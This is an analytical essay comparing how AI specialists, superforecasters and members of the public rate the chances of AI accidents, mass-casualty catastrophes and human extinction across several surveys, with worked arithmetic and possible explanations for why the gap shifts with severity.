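LEAP's experts are a more mixed group than the published AI researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 339 experts in the first three rounds: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute gives the four groups equal weight, so computer scientists count for a quarter of the result and economists and policy specialists together count for half. Many of the industry members also publish research, but the 62% still can't be taken as the view of AI researchers as a whole.

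It may not be far off, though. In the first three rounds, the four kinds of expert rarely differed by more than chance would explain. But those rounds covered progress in AI and its use in work, science and daily life, and agreement on topics like electricity consumption may not extend to disasters.

The institute wanted the sort of experts that policymakers would consult, so it invited highly cited authors, staff of leading AI companies and research staff at influential policy organisations, among others. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes a particular interest in AI risk, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who took part. When Murphy and colleagues gave these participants' answers less weight to correct for this, the results of the early rounds hardly changed.

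The public sample is harder to defend. The institute recruited it mainly from people who had put a lot of effort into its earlier online studies, some of which lasted weeks. It then weighted the answers to match the US population on age, gender, race, income, education and party, but weighting can't correct for the unusual patience of people who volunteer for this kind of study. In the early rounds, the median member of the public spent 29 minutes on each survey, about twice as long as pollsters usually ask for.

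The 2024 Pew survey by McClain and colleagues, which also asked about the next 20 years, offers a rough check on how unusual LEAP's public is. In the Pew survey, 56% of experts expected a positive effect, almost exactly LEAP's figure, but only 17% of the public did, compared with 42% of LEAP's. Differences in the answer choices could explain some of this, and so could the two years between the surveys, although other polls give no sign that Americans have warmed to AI since 2024. Most likely, LEAP's public thinks better of AI than most Americans do. If it is also less afraid of AI, a more typical sample might have given the accident more than 35%, and the gap of 27 percentage points would be smaller.

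### A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity

LEAP also asked about a global catastrophe in which AI directly causes more than 10% of humanity to die within five years. The experts answered once assuming slow progress, with AI still only a capable assistant in 2030, and once assuming rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical work by then.

| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
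|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the experts' medians. The institute's summary of the round omits the public's, so the LEAP question closest in topic to extinction can't yet show which group is more alarmed.

The experts' overall figure for 2100 must lie somewhere between 2% and 10%, and an answer from LEAP's first round helps to narrow it down. In 2025, the average expert gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress a 23% chance, which leaves 49% for something in between. If the danger in that middle case is as low as with slow progress, the total is

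0.28 × 2 + 0.49 × 2 + 0.23 × 10 = 3.8%,

and if it is as high as with rapid progress, the total is

0.28 × 2 + 0.49 × 10 + 0.23 × 10 = 7.8%.

This mixes averages with medians and answers from different years, so it can support only a rough range of 4% to 8%. That range is still about a tenth of the experts' figure for the accident.

### Extinction in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked both specialists and the public about extinction. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks estimated the chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. They wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade each other in teams. The college graduates who answered some of the same questions took no part in these debates.

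Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the medians for the AI experts and the superforecasters. The last column shows the graduates' answers as percentages.

| Extinction from AI by | AI experts | Superforecasters | Graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 1% |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 2% |

The AI experts were more alarmed than the graduates at every date, but only very slightly for 2050 and by one percentage point for 2100. For 2030, the experts' figure was twenty times the graduates' (0.02% versus 0.001%), but both are tiny, and few people can tell a chance of 1 in 5,000 from a chance of 1 in 100,000.

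The difference for 2100 is too fragile to show a reversal. It depends on 29 AI experts. The 21 who answered a follow-up survey after the tournament had a median original forecast of 2%, the same as the graduates', so the gap disappears without the other eight. The graduates' figure is at least as fragile, because it fell sharply when the institute asked for odds instead of a percentage.

The superforecasters' figure of 0.38% is more reliable because it is based on 88 answers, and it is about a fifth of the graduates' figure. If superforecasters count as experts, then experts were less alarmed than the public about extinction, but if only AI specialists count, experts were slightly more alarmed. Months of argument between superforecasters and AI specialists did little to narrow the gap between their estimates.

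The superforecasters and AI experts disagreed about more than how soon advanced AI would arrive. In the follow-up survey, both groups estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high.

In Hadshar's summary, many of the teams' arguments were about how AI could kill everybody. Those who thought it very unlikely said the logistics would be extremely hard, millions of people live in remote places and would take a lot of resources to reach, and humans would defend themselves. Others replied that AI could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or technologies nobody has invented yet, and that it might need to succeed only once.

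Hadshar also reports that the forecasters who were best at predicting other participants' answers tended to give lower odds of extinction. The best fifth of the AI experts gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with the graduates' 2%. But that group had only five people, and nobody knows whether skill at predicting colleagues' answers carries over to predicting events decades away.

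### The 12% of Americans who expected an "extremely bad" outcome

An older survey, published by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe in 2019, seems to offer another match. It asked Americans what effect high-level machine intelligence would have on humanity. According to AI Impacts, 12% chose the worst option, "extremely bad", which covered human extinction, and 22% chose "on balance bad". Another 21% expected a neutral effect, 21% a moderately good one and 5% an extremely good one, and 18% didn't know. In 2016, AI Impacts had asked published AI researchers about almost the same five outcomes, and their median probability for "extremely bad" was 5%.

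Each American picked one of the five outcomes, while each researcher divided 100% among them. Because the 12% is a share of people and the 5% is a probability, the difference doesn't mean that the public was more than twice as alarmed.

The public's answers say very little about the probability in people's minds. Leaving out those who didn't know, about 15% chose "extremely bad". If they chose the outcome they thought likeliest, they must have given it at least 20%, since there were five to choose from. With everyone else at zero, the average probability would be

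0.15 × 20 = 3%.

But someone who chose another outcome could still have given "extremely bad" almost 50%. In the most alarmed case, the average would be

0.15 × 100 + 0.85 × 50 = 57.5%.

The survey is consistent with any figure between 3% and 57%, so it can't show whether the public thought an extremely bad outcome was more likely than researchers did.

The surveys also defined high-level machine intelligence differently. Zhang and Dafoe asked the public about machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, while the researchers were asked about machines that outdo people at every task. Zhang told an interviewer from the Future of Life Institute that the researchers' higher bar might explain some of the difference in when the two groups expected such machines. She still thought the difference was large, and a pilot survey that gave the public the researchers'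 definition had produced dates similar to the main survey's. The typical American in the main survey saw a 54% chance that high-level machine intelligence would exist by 2028.

The survey is better evidence of overall judgement. More Americans expected a bad outcome than a good one (34% against 26%), while in 2016 the researchers' median probability for an extremely good outcome was four times that for an extremely bad one. Zhang and Dafoe also found a similar gap within the public. Among Americans with computer science or programming experience, 45% supported developing such machines, compared with 23% of the rest.

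### A lecture audience at Harvard

A self-selected audience can differ from AI researchers far more than the panel or tournament samples did. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard lecture in March 2026, where Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then took questions and objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who ran the survey with him. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

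The audience answered an adapted version of AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment. Even before Soares spoke, their mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers in 2023. At that point, 57% of the audience put the chance at 40% or more. After he spoke, the median rose to the 60–80% range and the mean to 56.9%.

The answer options may have contributed, because the middle range, 40–60%, was labeled "roughly a coin flip", which would suit respondents who had no idea what to answer.

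Another question in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* better isolates the effect of the audience, because other surveys had used exactly the same wording. The question was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the lecture, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of US voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. AI advanced a good deal between these surveys, but that can hardly explain a difference of more than 50 percentage points between two groups connected with the same university. People who choose to attend a lecture arguing that AI will kill everyone are not typical of Harvard or of the public.

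The audience also can't stand in for experts, because only eight of the 89 were faculty members or academic researchers. Of the ten people who said they knew the arguments about AI risk at an expert level, two lowered their answers after the lecture and none raised them. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject gave a higher probability afterward. This suggests that the arguments can alarm newcomers, at least briefly. The short texts in Field's survey of AI experts had not shown this. But the lecture had no comparison group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker.

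### The gap by outcome

The table compares specialists with the public within the same study. The last two rows come from studies in earlier sections, which used ratings instead of percentages.

| Outcome | Study | Specialists | Public | More alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | LEAP, 2026 | 62% | 35% | Specialists |
| Death of over 10% of people by 2100 | LEAP, 2026 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) | Not in the summary | Unknown |
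| Extinction by 2050 | Tournament, 2022 | 1.1% | 1% | Neither |
| Extinction by 2100 | Tournament, 2022 | 3% | 2% | Specialists, barely |
| "AI will destroy humanity" within ten years | Brauner and colleagues | Less likely | More likely | Public |
| Existential risks | *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* | Less likely | More likely | Public |

The specialists were clearly more alarmed than the public only about the mildest outcome. For extinction and similar disasters, one study found almost no difference and two found the public more alarmed.

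The change is sharpest among the superforecasters. In 2022 they gave extinction a probability of 0.38%, a fifth of the graduates' figure, but in 2026 they gave the accident twice the public's probability. Part of that contrast could be because superforecasters have come to take AI more seriously since 2022, and they might well give extinction a higher probability today. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026 alone, they raised their rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did.

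The evidence that the gap changes with severity is suggestive at best, because the studies differ in year, country and kind of specialist. Still, the pattern is regular enough to be worth explaining, and some explanations fit it much better than others.

### Knowing how accidents happen

Perhaps specialists can simply think of more ways for AI to cause an accident. Suppose there are ten separate ways, each with an 8% chance of killing 50 people by 2050. The chance that at least one of them happens is

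1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 57%.

Someone who can think of only four of them would get

1 − 0.92⁴ = 28%.

Those two people agree about every danger they both know of, but one gives a probability twice as high as the other's. The experts and the public in LEAP differ by a similar amount.

For extinction, thinking harder can have the opposite effect. Suppose AI could kill everyone only if it got past four obstacles, such as human defences and the difficulty of reaching remote islands, and it has a 30% chance of getting past each. Someone who thinks of just one obstacle would say 30%. Someone who thinks of all four would say

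0.3⁴ = 0.8%.

The tournament's sceptics argued in much the same way. Some of LEAP's forecasters added that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. On that view, a deadly accident makes a catastrophe less likely, so a forecaster can consistently give high odds to an accident and low odds to a catastrophe.

This explanation fits the pattern, but it doesn't seem to require any knowledge of AI. The superforecasters, who are not AI specialists, gave the highest odds for the accident and the lowest for extinction. But they spent a median of 90 minutes on each of LEAP's early surveys, twice as long as the experts and three times as long as the public. The habit of working through possibilities one by one may matter more than technical expertise. The explanation also fits the AI experts less well, since they gave extinction slightly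 higher odds than the graduates did, despite hearing the same objections as the superforecasters.

Specialists also expect faster AI progress than the public does. In LEAP's eighth round, the groups predicted when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public, which matches the order of their answers about the accident. More capable AI in more places means more chances for something to go wrong. This can explain why experts were more alarmed about the accident, but not why the gap shrinks or reverses as the outcome gets worse, because LEAP's experts thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe more likely too.

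### Answers near the middle of the scale

People who are unsure often answer near 50%, which raises a group's figure for anything very unlikely. This could explain why the public gave extinction higher odds than researchers did in 2023. If members of the public had shared the researchers' 5% but moved 22% of the way towards 50%, they would have answered

5 + 0.22 × 45 = 15%,

which was in fact their median.

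The same habit can't explain why the public's estimate for the accident was lower than the experts'. If the public had shared the experts' 62% and moved 22% of the way towards 50%, its answer would have been about 59%. Even a larger shift towards 50% couldn't have taken the answer below 50%, and the public's median was 35%.

The 15% isn't strong evidence for the habit either. The most common answer in Rethink Priorities' survey was about 1%, so any pull towards the middle must have come from only some respondents.

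A related explanation fits the figures better. Members of the public may give a middling answer, say around 25%, to any alarming question about AI, without adjusting it much for how bad the outcome is. That would put them below the experts for the accident and above the researchers for extinction. The public's answers do vary less. They gave 35% for 50 deaths and 15% for extinction, while LEAP's experts gave 62% for the deaths and the researchers gave 5% for extinction.

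But these are four different groups of people. The graduates in the tournament put the chance of extinction at only 2%, which is not a middling estimate. If the idea is right, it applies to only some samples of the public.

### Who joins a panel

Selection is a problem, but it doesn't easily explain this pattern. If worried specialists were more likely to join LEAP, they would raise the experts' figure for every kind of disaster, and probably most for the catastrophes they worry about. The experts' figures should then exceed the public's by more as the outcome gets worse, but the table shows, if anything, the reverse.

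Differences in who was sampled from the public are a more plausible explanation. LEAP's volunteers seem to have unusually favorable views of AI, which could lower the odds they give for an accident, while Rethink Priorities adjusted its sample to resemble US adults in general. Some of the apparent change with severity may therefore come from comparing experts with two different samples of the public.

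The best test would be to compare the same people's answers about outcomes of different severity. LEAP's ninth round asked members of the public about both the accident and the global catastrophe. If the people who gave the accident 35% also gave the catastrophe 15% or 20%, well above the experts' range, the public would be less alarmed than the experts about the accident but more alarmed about the catastrophe. Differences between samples couldn't explain that reversal, because both answers would come from the same panel. If they gave the catastrophe 1% or 2%, the public would be less alarmed than the experts about both.
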